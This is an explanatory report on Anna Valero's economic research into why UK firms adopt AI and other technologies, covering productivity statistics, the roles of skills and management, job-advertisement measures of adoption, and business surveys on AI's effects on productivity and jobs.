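# Anna Valero's research on how firms adopt AI and other advanced technologies

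## Who is Anna Valero, and why does she study technology adoption?

Anna Valero is an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE) who studies productivity, meaning how much firms, regions and countries produce for the work they put in. In much of her research, she studies why one firm adopts an existing productive technology, such as artificial intelligence (AI), while a similar firm does not. She does nearly all of this work with other economists.

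Valero began her career in audit and economic consulting at the accountancy firm Deloitte and completed her doctorate in economics in 2018, according to her LSE profile. She is now a Professor in Practice at LSE. She directs the Growth Programme at the university's Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) and is also deputy director of the Programme on Innovation and Diffusion. CEP lists the invention and adoption of new technologies among her current research areas, along with industrial strategy, the move to net zero and the economic role of universities. She also sat on the steering group of the Economy 2030 Inquiry, a joint project of CEP and the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that focuses on living standards.

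### Advising the Treasury

Chancellors from both main parties have appointed Valero to advisory roles. Jeremy Hunt, a Conservative, named her to his Economic Advisory Council on 18 April 2023, as the Treasury reported in *Chancellor announces three new Economic Advisory Council members*. The council's members met regularly to discuss the economy and served independently. In 2024-25, after the general election, she worked in the Treasury on the Council of Economic Advisers under Labour's Rachel Reeves. She was "extensively involved" in the white paper on the Industrial Strategy, the government's plan for its chosen growth sectors, according to the later notice *Chancellor appoints Industrial Strategy adviser*.

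That notice announced her return in a smaller role. Under HM Treasury's *Terms of reference*, she would serve as Industrial Strategy Adviser, unpaid, for one day a week from 23 October 2025 to 23 October 2026, with a possible extension. Her duties included identifying where government might do more to support innovation, for example in technology adoption, and improving officials' knowledge of what works abroad. The role excluded higher education policy and funding. The terms don't show which policies she recommended, because she worked with officials confidentially.

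Valero had left her role as an adviser to Reeves by 14 October 2026, nine days before her original term was due to end. That day she gave evidence to the Commons Treasury Committee ahead of John Healey's first Budget as Chancellor, and the committee's page for the inquiry, *Budget 2026* (2026), lists her as a former adviser. In August 2026, she, Niki Barbas and John Van Reenen had released *UK national productivity trends* (2026), which examines whether official statistics measure British productivity correctly. Its findings have changed the problem she works on.

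### How far behind is the UK?

Economists usually measure labour productivity as output per hour worked or output per worker. UK growth in both measures slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, but the slowdown in output per hour now looks milder than it did when Valero and her colleagues wrote most of their work on it. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had relied on the hours people reported in its Labour Force Survey. Those reports increasingly overstated the time worked, which made growth in output per hour look too low.

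In September 2026, the ONS published a better method for measuring productivity, which combines several sources on the labour market. In *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, Cliodhna Taylor (2026), the ONS's head of productivity statistics, estimates that output per hour grew by 1.3% a year between 2009 and 2019, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.7%. In the Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026), Hannah Slaughter and Simon Pittaway start in 2007, before the recession, and find growth of 1.0% a year to 2019 instead of 0.5%. The revision moves the UK from second worst in the G7 over that period to second best. Taylor still considers the slowdown significant.

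Even after the revision, the UK is less productive than its neighbours. Slaughter and Pittaway's figures put output per hour 10% higher in France and 20% higher in Germany, which means the UK falls short by about 9% and 17%. The government's *Technology Adoption Review* (2025), using comparisons from before the revision, gave larger shortfalls of 14% and 22%. Slaughter and Pittaway conclude that the causes of the deficit predate the financial crisis. If they are right, the long-standing features of British firms that Valero studies become a more likely explanation than the shock of 2008.

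Growth has improved recently. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5% higher than a year earlier and 8.8% above its 2019 level. Barbas and colleagues had already found a recovery in output per worker by using payroll tax records to count employees. Their baseline estimate was a 2.8% rise between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with a survey-based figure of only 0.3%.

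Productivity also varies widely within the UK. Financial News' *London output per hour stays 28.2% above UK average but stalls* (2026) reports that London's output per hour is 28.2% above the UK average but has grown more slowly since 2019 than any other region's, while the North West's has grown fastest. Taylor advises caution with the new regional figures, because the ONS still builds them from the old survey of hours and then scales them to the revised national total. The spread between firms is far larger. The Resolution Foundation's press release *Misdiagnosis of Britain's productivity problems are distracting policymakers* (2021) estimates that a worker in the most productive tenth of UK firms produces 16 times as much as one in the least productive tenth.

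### Why invention is not enough

Some of that spread comes from differences between industries, and no policy will remove it. But where leading firms already use a better technology, others could in principle catch up without anyone inventing anything new. Economists call a firm's decision to start using an existing technology *adoption*, and the technology's spread across firms and places over time *diffusion*. Both matter most for a *general-purpose technology*, which is usable across most of the economy and prompts further innovation, as electricity and computing did. AI may also be a general-purpose technology.

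An invention has to pass through several stages before it raises national productivity. A firm must first hear of the technology, see a use for it and pay for it, and digital tools tend to have high initial costs for software and data. The firm must then change how it works. The Economics Observatory, which explains economic research to the public, points out that information technology makes information cheaper to move around, but that this improves decisions only if the people who receive the information have the skills and authority to act on it. So the firm has to train staff, organise its data and perhaps let different people make some decisions. Research on the computing boom of the 1990s found that the full return on such investments could take years to arrive. One firm's gains are too small to affect the national figure much, so productivity rises noticeably only once many firms,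 or some very large ones, have made the same changes.

Behind these stages lies *complementarity*, the case in which having more of one thing raises the return to another. Write *V*(*a*, *s*) for a firm's output per hour, where *a* is 1 if it uses AI and 0 if it does not, and *s* is 1 if it has trained its staff to work with AI and 0 otherwise. AI and training are complements if

*V*(1, 1) − *V*(0, 1) > *V*(1, 0) − *V*(0, 0).

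AI adds more in a firm with trained staff than in one without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output per hour is £40 with neither AI nor training, £41 with AI alone, £42 with training alone and £46 with both. AI then adds £1 an hour in the untrained firm and £4 in the trained one. If the system costs £2 for each hour worked, the untrained firm is right to refuse it. Managers who don't adopt AI are therefore not necessarily ignorant or timid, and a campaign to sell AI to untrained firms would do them little good unless they also trained their staff.

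There is evidence that real firms behave this way. The Economics Observatory cites a study in which American manufacturers that used data for predictive analytics had higher sales and productivity, provided they had also invested in suitable hardware, skills and organisation. The Productivity Institute (2026), a UK research body, concludes from around 80 studies that isolated policy measures on skills or digital adoption bring limited returns when they do not fit the way firms are organised.

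Complementary investments take time, so measured productivity dips before it rises, a pattern called the *productivity J-curve*. The same imaginary firm has ten staff who each work 1,500 hours a year. It buys an AI system and spends part of the next two years training people and redesigning their jobs.

| Year | Hours spent on training and redesign | Hours spent on goods and services for sale | Output per hour of that work | Total output | Measured output per hour, all hours |
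|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 0 | 15,000 | £40 | £600,000 | £40.00 |
| First | 1,500 | 13,500 | £40 | £540,000 | £36.00 |
| Second | 750 | 14,250 | £42 | £598,500 | £39.90 |
| Third | 0 | 15,000 | £46 | £690,000 | £46.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, recovers almost to its old level in the second and ends 15% above where it began. The first-year dip is partly due to accounting. Staff spent 1,500 hours developing a better way of working, which has lasting value, but national accounts mostly do not record that work as investment. Counting those hours at £40 each would add £60,000 to output and eliminate the dip.

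The same example may explain why a whole economy can respond so slowly. If there are many firms of this size, with a tenth in their first year of adoption, a tenth in their third and the rest not adopting, average output per hour is £40.20. This is a rise of 0.5%, even though the firms in their third year have gained 15%.

The J-curve is hard to test because a firm in its first year of adoption looks just like one that has bought useless software. A rival explanation for weak productivity growth is that digital inventions are less valuable than electricity was. The Economics Observatory thinks the evidence increasingly favours slow diffusion, since digital tools seem to be helping a minority of already productive businesses extend their lead over the rest. That is suggestive, but well-run firms may also be the first to buy new tools, so some of their lead may come from good management.

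### The diagnosis in *Business time*

Valero and four co-authors, Juliana Oliveira Cunha, Jesse Kozler, Pablo Shah and Greg Thwaites, examined the state of UK firms for the Economy 2030 Inquiry in *Business time: how ready are UK firms for the decisive decade?* (2021). They thought it was a misdiagnosis to blame a "long tail" of unproductive firms, as much of the British debate did at the time. The gap between the best and worst UK firms is huge, but it was similar in other countries and had been broadly stable. (This is in some tension with the finding that leading firms across the rich world have been pulling away.) They also calculated that a 10% improvement among the 40% of workers in low-productivity firms would raise overall productivity by only 1.2%, because, as the figures imply, these workers produce only about 12% of output. Plenty of small firms are productive, so this is not a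 case against helping small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), usually defined as those with fewer than 250 employees.

The UK's mix of industries didn't explain the gap either. The weakness ran through most sectors, and Oliveira Cunha and colleagues traced it to low investment and a lack of capital. According to their summary, which FE News reprinted in *The Economic 2030 Inquiry* (2021), business investment in 2019 was 10% of GDP, compared with an average of 13% in France, Germany and the US. Business spending on research and development was 1.2% of GDP, compared with 2%. French workers each had over 40% more capital, such as equipment and buildings, which the researchers judged enough to explain the whole productivity gap with France. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible. If capital earns a third of national income, as textbooks commonly assume, 40% more capital per worker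 multiplies output per worker by 1.4 to the power of one third. That is an increase of about 12%, close to the current French lead in output per hour.

Management was the other weakness. In surveys of how firms set targets, monitor performance and handle staff, only 11% of UK firms were as well managed as the best quarter of American firms. Those surveys date from 2004 to 2014, and management might have improved since, according to the report.

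The finding on technology was less dramatic, with the UK "middling" in international comparisons of digitisation. Its firms' digital intensity was only slightly above the average for EU countries, and larger firms did relatively better than smaller ones, according to the passage quoted in the review by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. The digital intensity index published by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, illustrates what such comparisons count. A firm reaches the "basic" level by using at least four of twelve technologies, and 56% of EU companies had done so by 2021, as Agence Europe reported in *More than half of EU companies reached a "basic" level* (2022). This kind of index gives little indication of how well firms use their technologies. A country can also be average overall but weak in particular technologies. The OECD's *The state of SME technology adoption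 in the United Kingdom* describes the UK's performance on robotics as surprisingly weak given its manufacturing history.

Other researchers have confirmed the difference by size. For *Are digital-using UK firms more productive?*, the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE) linked three official datasets covering around 11,000 firms. It found that large firms were more digitally intensive than small ones, and that adopters were more productive than non-adopters. As before, the productivity difference may partly reflect which firms choose to adopt.

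*Business time* described UK productivity growth since the financial crisis as less than half that of its peers. Since the ONS revision, that no longer holds for the years before the pandemic. The report's argument about productivity levels holds up better, because it rests on investment, management and skills, and the revision changed only the count of hours. Raising investment would be a slow remedy. Oliveira Cunha and colleagues estimated that raising total investment by 5 percentage points of GDP, paid for out of consumption, would add 8 percentage points to GDP growth over 20 years, but that consumption would take 15 years to recover from its initial fall.

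Which firms use new technology depends on more than investment. The report cited research showing that skilled workers and managers are more likely to adopt productive technologies successfully. Valero later examined this link for AI in a study of scientific and technical skills.

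## Which skills and management practices lead firms to adopt AI?

Before she worked on AI, Valero studied another kind of technology, management practices. Some manufacturers set clear targets, track production closely and promote people on merit. Many of their rivals don't, though they could copy these practices. Valero and Andy Feng, then an economist at Singapore's trade ministry, asked whether a shortage of educated workers helps explain why.

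### Why skills and management go together

*Skill-biased management* (Feng and Valero, 2020) uses the World Management Survey, whose interviewers telephone manufacturing plants and score their management practices. Plants with more graduates score higher, but that could be because well-run firms attract graduates. So Feng and Valero used measures of skill that no single plant controls. They estimated the driving time from each plant to its nearest university in 19 countries, and how much extra pay a degree earned in each region in 13.

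They argue that universities add graduates to the local workforce, which lowers the degree premium (the extra pay firms must offer graduates), so firms hire more of them. If graduates raise the return to good management, those firms will also manage better. The data fitted each part of this argument. Regions with more universities per head had more graduates and a lower degree premium. Plants far from a university, or facing a high premium, employed fewer graduates and had lower management scores.

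The effect is small for a single firm. In *Education and management practices*, Valero (2021) applied the estimate to US states and found that a degree premium one standard deviation higher went with management scores 0.048 standard deviations lower. States differ much less than plants do, so this still amounts to 18% of the variation between states. Feng's doctoral thesis, *Essays on human capital* (2013), has a far larger estimate, in which one standard deviation more graduates improves management by half a standard deviation. That estimate holds only if universities affect nearby firms solely through the graduates they supply, and if well-run firms don't choose sites near universities. Valero accepts that she and Feng could not rule out that kind of site choice, although they found no difference for firms founded after their nearest university.

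Feng and Valero (2020), in *Firms closer to universities tend to have better management practices*, explain why skills and management might reinforce each other. Educated workers are more likely to show initiative and to cope with flexible production in which people on the shop floor make decisions. But skills and management could also be substitutes, since a firm might not bother to track very able workers.

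The evidence suggests that good management and skilled workers complement each other, but the results of the most direct test were tentative. Feng and Valero examined whether good management raised output more where skills were plentiful. Among single-plant firms, the effect was larger nearer to universities. Results for their other two measures of skill were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Causation may also run in both directions. Valero cites a German study in which better-managed plants were more likely to recruit able workers and less likely to lay them off.

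Universities with business departments did not have a stronger effect than others, which suggests that universities helped mainly through general education rather than by teaching management or advising local firms. But we can't tell from a count of graduates which skills matter, and the count leaves out what people learn through vocational courses or at work. Valero's next study separated scientific and technical skills from degrees in general.

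### Finding AI in job advertisements

Valero wrote *The New Wave?* (2024) with Mirko Draca, Max Nathan, Viet Nguyen-Tien, Juliana Oliveira-Cunha and Anna Rosso. The paper compares two waves of technology in the UK. The first was the personal computer, whose spread they measured in 2000-02. The second was cloud computing, together with machine learning and artificial intelligence (ML/AI), from 2012 to 2019, before generative AI was widespread.

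The researchers used 59.9 million UK job advertisements, which the data company Lightcast had collected online, because ordinary business surveys offered too little detail on who was using these technologies. They reasoned that a firm seeking staff who know machine learning is probably using it.

They took their keywords from earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and four co-authors. Bloom's team began with 17 million two-word phrases from US patents and removed those that were common in everyday English by 1970. From the rest, they chose phrases that were prominent in heavily cited patents and that company executives had begun to mention much more often when presenting results to investors. They sorted these into 29 technologies, added similar phrases and checked them against real advertisements, which left 221 phrases.

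Draca and colleagues searched each advertisement for these phrases and marked a technology as present if any of its phrases appeared. Advertisements for chefs and cleaners initially matched cloud computing because they invited applicants to import a CV from cloud storage. The researchers removed such text and inspected other unlikely matches, such as florist jobs that appeared to require cloud expertise.

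They measured adoption in two ways. On the *extensive margin*, a firm counts as an adopter in a given year if at least one of its advertisements mentions the technology. The *intensive margin* is the share of its advertisements that mention it. A firm with 200 advertisements, four of which mention machine learning, is an adopter with an intensity of 2%.

The researchers checked their cloud measure against an official survey of firms that buy cloud services and found a correlation of 0.73 across nine broad sectors in 2019. The survey had no question on AI, so they compared their ML/AI measure with four kinds of "big data" analysis, and the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.86. These results give reasonable support for the cloud measure and weaker support for the ML/AI one. The comparison covers few sectors and can't show whether the measures identify the right firms within each sector.

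### Were STEM skills more important than degrees?

The first analysis covers 206 Travel-to-Work Areas, which are local labour markets drawn from commuting patterns. For each technology, Draca and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

*A* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ ln(*D*) + *b*₂ ln(*S*) + controls + error

Here *A* is adoption in the area, *D* is the ratio of graduates to non-graduates, and *S* is the ratio of workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) occupations to other workers. The skill figures come from the Census and predate the adoption figures by eight to eleven years. The controls include population density, unemployment, manufacturing's share of jobs and whether the area is London. For cloud and ML/AI, the fullest version also controls for broadband coverage and earlier use of PCs. The researchers also adjusted adoption for the industries and sizes of the firms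 in each area, so that a town would not score highly just because it had many software companies.

The coefficients below are in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. The first means that an area with STEM skills one standard deviation higher, but the same level of degrees, had PC use 0.27 standard deviations higher.

| Technology | STEM skills | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| PCs, 2000-02 | 0.27 (0.08) | 0.15 (0.07) |
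| Cloud, 2019 | 0.27 (0.15) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| ML/AI, 2019 | 0.35 (0.14) | 0.03 (0.10) |

In Draca and colleagues' estimates, STEM skills clearly outweigh degrees only for ML/AI. The two are about equal for cloud, and STEM skills already mattered for PCs. The STEM coefficient rises from 0.27 for PCs to 0.35 for ML/AI, but that difference is well within the margin of error. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that STEM skills became much more important in the second wave. The larger change is in degrees, which had some association with PC use and almost none with ML/AI once the equation included STEM skills.

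Even the ML/AI result depends on adjusting for industry and firm size. When the researchers drop that adjustment in an appendix, the pattern reverses, and ML/AI adoption is significantly linked to degrees but not to STEM skills. Both results could be right. Places with many graduates may attract the industries that use AI most, while a local supply of technical workers may matter more among similar firms in the same industry. A mayor trying to attract AI firms might care more about the unadjusted result.

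### What kind of firm advertised for AI skills?

The second analysis follows 1,855 large recruiters that each posted at least 100 advertisements a year on average. Only a third of all advertisements name the employer, since recruitment agencies post most of the others. Among the advertisements that name the employer, these large recruiters account for 56% of cloud vacancies and over 70% of ML/AI vacancies. The analysis largely leaves out small firms, whose slow adoption most worries policymakers.

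The equation for firms is:

*Y* = *c*₁*S* + *c*₂*H* + *c*₃*M* + controls + error

*Y* is 1 if the firm advertised for the technology that year and 0 otherwise. *S* is the share of its 2012 advertisements that were for STEM jobs. *H* and *M* are the shares for other high-skill and middle-skill jobs, with low-skill jobs as the comparison group. The controls are year, industry and firm size.

The estimate of *c*₁ is 0.706 for cloud and 0.560 for ML/AI. In the top fifth of firms by STEM share, an average of 33.6% of advertisements in 2012 were for STEM jobs, and in the bottom fifth there were none. The predicted differences in adoption are therefore:

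- cloud: 0.336 × 0.706 = 0.237, or 23.7 percentage points
- ML/AI: 0.336 × 0.560 = 0.188, or 18.8 percentage points

These differences are large given average adoption rates over the whole period of 34% for cloud and 17% for ML/AI. But because the equation holds *H* and *M* fixed, it compares a firm that hires STEM workers with one that fills the same posts with low-skilled staff. Other professionals are a fairer comparison. Subtracting their coefficients (0.213 for cloud and 0.090 for ML/AI) from the STEM coefficients before calculating the gaps reduces the gaps to 16.6 points for cloud and 15.8 for ML/AI. STEM skills still have a strong link with adoption, particularly of ML/AI.

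Among STEM workers, computing professionals had the strongest link with cloud adoption, and scientists had the strongest link with ML/AI adoption. Firms that recruited many managers, lawyers or sales staff were not much more likely to adopt either technology. Good management may still matter, since a firm can employ many managers and be badly run.

The share of these firms advertising for ML/AI skills rose from 5% in 2012 to 28% in 2019, and the 20 firms with the most ML/AI vacancies accounted for a smaller share of the total, down from about 60% to 40%. But as AI spread over the decade, the gap in adoption rates between the most STEM-intensive firms and the rest widened.

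The two trends are compatible because they compare different groups. The top fifth contains about 370 firms, so vacancies can spread from 20 leaders to hundreds of similar firms without reaching the rest. As a hypothetical example, if ML/AI vacancies rose from 0.5% to 2.5% of all vacancies at STEM-intensive firms and from 0.1% to 0.5% at other firms, both shares would grow fivefold, but the gap between them would widen from 0.4 to 2 percentage points.

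Draca and colleagues contrast this with classical diffusion, in which a technology spreads until it reaches nearly everyone who can use it, and they expect ML/AI to widen inequalities between firms and regions. That seems premature because, in most accounts of diffusion, keen adopters pull ahead and others catch up later, so a gap that widens in the first decade could either last or close. The researchers acknowledge that they are comparing PCs, which have finished spreading, with AI, which has not.

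### Do STEM skills cause adoption?

Draca and colleagues describe their results as "robust associations" and do not claim to have shown that STEM skills cause adoption. The firm analysis needs particular caution because it measures both skills and adoption from job advertisements. A firm that recruits machine-learning engineers every year has a high STEM share in 2012 and also counts as an adopter from 2012 onwards, so the link between its skills and adoption reflects little more than its continued hiring of the same kind of people.

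This can't be the whole explanation, because only 5% of the firms advertised for ML/AI skills in 2012 and most of the adopters came later. But a milder version of the problem remains, because a company that is always hiring programmers has many chances to mention machine learning in an advertisement, while a retailer that buys an AI forecasting system and trains its existing staff may never mention it. The measure also can't distinguish firms that develop AI from firms that only use it. Firms that develop AI need scientists almost by definition, so they may account for some of the STEM effect.

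This problem affects the area analysis less, because its skill figures come from the Census. But the analysis still measures adoption through hiring, and firms may be more willing to advertise technical jobs where they expect technical workers to apply. It also can't rule out that some other local advantage, such as a cluster of innovative companies, both attracts STEM workers and leads firms to adopt AI.

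### Has generative AI made skills less important?

All of this evidence predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Employees can use a chatbot without knowing any machine learning, so firms may now need STEM skills less. Draca and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that STEM-intensive firms will produce applications that other firms then adopt. They still expect inequality to grow as long as firms with more AI expertise are also more productive.

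*More than just plug and play* (2026), by Diane Coyle, Nghi Nguyen, John Lourenze Poquiz and Rebecca Riley, provides early British evidence from after the release, on management but not STEM skills. It uses an ONS survey that scored firms' management practices in 2020 and asked many of the same firms about AI in 2023. Because the scores came first, AI can't have caused them. The survey's definition of AI explicitly included chatbots.

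Half of the firms in the linked surveys said AI was not applicable to their business. Coyle and colleagues excluded these, along with firms that were only testing AI or didn't know whether they used it. Of the remaining 1,292 firms, about a third used AI. The management score runs from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Its coefficient was between 0.24 and 0.27, with controls for size, industry, age and region, so a firm that scored one standard deviation higher was about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI, which is a modest difference.

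Tracking key performance indicators and setting targets stood out among the four groups of practices. Continuous improvement and employment practices (such as training and promotion on merit) had smaller coefficients that were not statistically significant. Coyle and colleagues suggest that measuring performance helps a firm to judge whether an AI system is worth having and to coordinate the people who must use it. The ranking of the four groups is less certain than the overall result because their estimates are imprecise and overlap.

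Who makes the decisions may also matter. Among firms with several sites, those that reserved decisions about new products for headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI. Staff close to the work may be better at spotting uses for it, but firms that let their sites make these decisions probably differ in other ways too.

Management scores did not predict the use of robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment, and their link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as their link with AI. Coyle and colleagues argue that AI makes special demands on management. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the results may differ because AI was new in 2023 and the other technologies were established. Three-quarters of the firms in the linked surveys already used cloud computing, which left little room for good management to make a difference. If novelty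 is the reason, the link with AI should weaken as AI becomes routine.

A robustness check by Coyle and colleagues suggests that well-managed firms were more likely to try AI, but it provides no evidence that they were more likely to move from a trial to regular use. The coefficient on management rose to 0.34 when the researchers counted firms that were testing AI as adopters, but it was negative and statistically insignificant when they compared users only with testers.

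Skills could still affect AI adoption indirectly, by improving management, but the available estimates suggest that this effect is small. Valero calculated that a degree premium one standard deviation higher lowers management scores by 0.048 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of management corresponds to 4 points of AI adoption, the indirect effect is about 0.2 points. Even the much larger estimate in Feng's thesis implies only 2 points for each standard deviation of graduates. This calculation is crude because it combines data on American states, manufacturing plants in 19 countries and British firms from many industries.

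It is harder to say whether STEM skills still matter directly, because Coyle and colleagues did not measure workers' skills. They did find that 41% of AI users carried out or planned research and development in 2021, compared with 46% of non-users. This is some evidence that AI is no longer used mainly by firms with many scientists, but the comparison doesn't adjust for industry or firm size. Two French studies from 2026, one by Alessia Lo Turco and the other by Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli, examine which firms adopt AI, and the second separates firms that buy it from those that develop it. As Coyle and colleagues point out, both use data collected before 2022, so they can't show whether a firm that only buys generative AI needs STEM staff.

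## What do firms say about using AI, and has it made them more productive?

Valero and her colleagues asked managers what their firms use AI for and whether it has made the firms more productive, which job advertisements can't show. They did this in surveys that CEP designed with the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the employers' body. The first two surveys were mainly about the pandemic. The third, in May 2024, covered AI in detail.

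### The pandemic surveys

| Survey | Firms | Share that had adopted new digital technologies | Leading barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 375 | Over 60%, since March 2020 | Economic uncertainty, finance |
| July 2021 | 425 | 75%, since March 2020 | Lack of skills |
| May 2024 | 400 | About two-thirds, since the pandemic | Finance |

Capucine Riom and Valero presented the first results on LSE's business blog. The vast majority of firms that had adopted something new said that Covid-19 had prompted or accelerated it. Four years later, Oliveira-Cunha, Serra-Lorenzo and Valero (2024) report in *What an LSE-CBI survey found about AI adoption in UK firms* that 70% of adopters in the 2024 survey said the pandemic had prompted or accelerated their digital adoption. Nearly a quarter said it had started a continuing process. Only 17% said the energy crisis had sped up adoption, and 6% said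 it had caused delays.

A manager may correctly say that the pandemic sped up one purchase but not know how many others it delayed. *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis*, which followed German firms over time, found that firms clearly shifted towards tools for remote work, but that the pandemic slowed the spread of new technologies overall. British statistics show no lasting surge either. The UK government's *UK innovation survey 2025* (2026) classes 34% of businesses as "innovation active" in 2022-24, down from 36% in 2020-22.

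The firms in the CEP-CBI surveys were also unrepresentative. Valero, Riom and Oliveira-Cunha (2021) acknowledge in *The business response to Covid-19 one year on* that large firms and manufacturers were overrepresented in the second sample, and that its firms were probably more innovative than average. Adjusting for firm size lowered the adoption rates. An ONS survey of nearly 40,000 firms found even lower rates, although 46% of respondents answered "not sure". Different firms took part in each CEP-CBI survey, which may be why the adoption rate in the table falls between 2021 and 2024 even though the later survey covered a longer period.

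Comparisons between firms in the same survey are safer. Valero and colleagues used the second survey to estimate how eleven firm characteristics were related to adoption. Firms with fewer than 50 employees were 10.6 percentage points less likely than larger firms to have adopted new digital technologies since March 2020. Firms that had adopted such technologies in the three years before the pandemic were 13.9 points more likely to have done so again. The standard errors are 4.9 and 6.4 points, so the size of both gaps is uncertain, but the first survey showed the same pattern.

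Valero and colleagues concluded that the performance gap between more and less digitised firms might widen. They had some direct evidence for this, as adopters with earlier digital experience were 14.7 percentage points more likely than other adopters to say that the new technology had made workers more productive. The standard error was 8.3 points, however, so the difference could be due to chance.

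### What firms were doing with AI in May 2024

A quarter of firms in the third survey had invested in AI during the 2020s, and another 23% planned to. The definition of AI was broad and included chatbots. Each of the most common technologies, such as cloud computing and cyber security, had attracted investment from 65-70% of firms. Oliveira-Cunha and colleagues first reported on 400 firms, and their later report, *Innovation through crises in the 2020s* (2025), covers 373.

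The researchers also asked which parts of the business used AI, because most surveys stop at whether a firm uses it at all.

| Business function | Using or trialling AI |
|---|---|
| IT | Nearly 30% |
| Marketing and sales | Nearly 30% |
| Production | About 20% |
| Management and administration | About 20% |
| Engineering | About 20% |
| Transport, logistics and facilities maintenance | Lower |

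The share of firms using or trialling AI in IT is higher than the share that had invested in AI. Some firms were evidently using AI without considering it an investment, perhaps through free chatbots. The answers don't show how many people in each department used AI, or how often.

The most common answer was that AI had made no difference yet, whether to turnover, profits, workforce size, training or resilience. Managers were far more hopeful about the next five to ten years, and over 40% expected AI to benefit each of these except workforce size. Earlier surveys are a reason to discount these hopes. In 2020, more than 70% of firms expected new technology to raise their profits, but adopters reported less favourable results a year later. Valero and colleagues attributed the gap to optimism bias.

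### Why was money less of a barrier to AI?

Finance was the most common barrier to digital technology in general, cited by 55% of firms. Lack of information came next, followed by skills and uncertainty about policy and technology. For AI, lack of information was a bigger problem and finance a much smaller one. Oliveira-Cunha and colleagues suggest that firms needed less money because AI applications had become easy to obtain, and lacked information because the technology was changing quickly and its uses were not yet clear.

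This is plausible, but it may apply only to the first step in adopting AI. A chatbot subscription costs little, while the training and reorganisation behind the productivity J-curve can cost a lot. About half of the firms had neither invested in AI nor planned to, so many respondents had little reason to know what using it well would cost. Finance could become a larger barrier as firms learn these costs.

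More recent answers come from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 67% of adopters and 78% of firms planning to adopt cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of what AI could do for them as a barrier. That category combines two barriers that Valero's survey kept separate, so it can't show which matters more. But two-thirds of firms that already use AI report this problem, so adopting AI evidently doesn't solve it.

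Among firms that had not adopted AI, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return, and some may well be right.

### Are the answers good news for workers?

About 20% of firms in the 2024 survey said that replacing tasks done by people was a consideration in adopting AI, and twice as many cited new or better processes, products or services. Oliveira-Cunha and colleagues concluded that, for their sample, "we can take a more positive view of AI when it comes to workers". They also noted that 9% of firms reported a positive effect on workforce size so far, and 3% a negative one. While 22% expected a positive effect on employment and 13% a negative one, most expected none or were unsure.

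The nine-point gap between optimists and pessimists is probably not due to chance, since its standard error would be about 3 points in a random sample of 381 firms. It is harder to tell what the gap means for jobs, because each firm counts equally in the survey, whether it has ten employees or ten thousand. If, among 100 firms, 22 small ones each hired one extra person and 13 large ones each cut 20 jobs, the optimists would outnumber the pessimists but employment would fall by 238.

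The figures on motives also understate how many potential users wanted to replace tasks. The question had 374 answers, but only about 48% of firms had invested in AI or planned to. If all the firms that cited replacing tasks were in that group, they made up about 42% of it. On the same assumption, about 83% wanted better processes, which is still twice as many. But the two motives overlap, since a better way of handling invoices may need fewer clerks.

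The pandemic surveys offer a precedent, though they covered different technologies. In 2020, only 10-15% of adopters expected their new technologies and practices to reduce the need for employees. In 2021, 16% of adopters said digital technology had reduced their need for workers, and 13% said it had increased that need.

Google, which sells AI to businesses, helped fund the 2024 survey, alongside the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder. Google's funding is a reason to want confirmation from other sources, though it isn't evidence of bias.

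The best later evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years, but on average the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three, with larger cuts at large firms. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

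The executives also expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and productivity by 1.4%. Growth in output per worker is roughly output growth minus employment growth, so nearly half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people.

There are few signs of redundancies so far. In ONS data from June 2026, reported by The Next Web, only 4% of British businesses using AI said it had reduced their headcount. Firms can also shrink without dismissing anyone. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's agents, who talk to businesses around the country, hear that AI is making firms less likely to hire or to replace people who leave.

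Valero's survey suggests that in 2024 more managers were interested in using AI to improve what their firms did than to replace people, but it is weak evidence that AI will increase employment.

### How many firms use AI now?

In the government's survey, 32% of UK businesses had adopted AI in early 2026, double the 16% a year earlier. The two waves look broadly comparable. The first covered 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, according to Technopolis Group, which helped to run it. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) reports that the second covered the same topics in 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April 2026. With samples this large, chance can't explain a 16-point rise.

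Part of the rise could still reflect a change in how people understood the question. The share of businesses calling AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%, and some managers may only now have recognised the AI in software they already had.

Other surveys also show rapid growth, though from different starting points. Quinn's *35% of UK SMEs Using AI as Adoption Spikes* reports a British Chambers of Commerce finding that 35% of SMEs used AI in 2025, up from 25% in 2024. The Chambers' *Major jump in tech adoption* puts the figure at about half by early 2026. The UK government's adoption plan for the digital sector gives a lower ONS figure of 25% of all firms in December 2025. Yotzov and colleagues found 69% across their four countries, and note that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

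Much of this variation comes from differences in which firms respond and what counts as using AI. Larger firms are more likely to use AI (52% did in the government's 2026 survey), so a sample with many large firms produces a higher figure. This helps explain why Valero's survey found a quarter of firms investing in AI in May 2024, while the government found only 16% using it a year later. Her figure better describes the larger, more established firms that the CBI reaches than British business as a whole.

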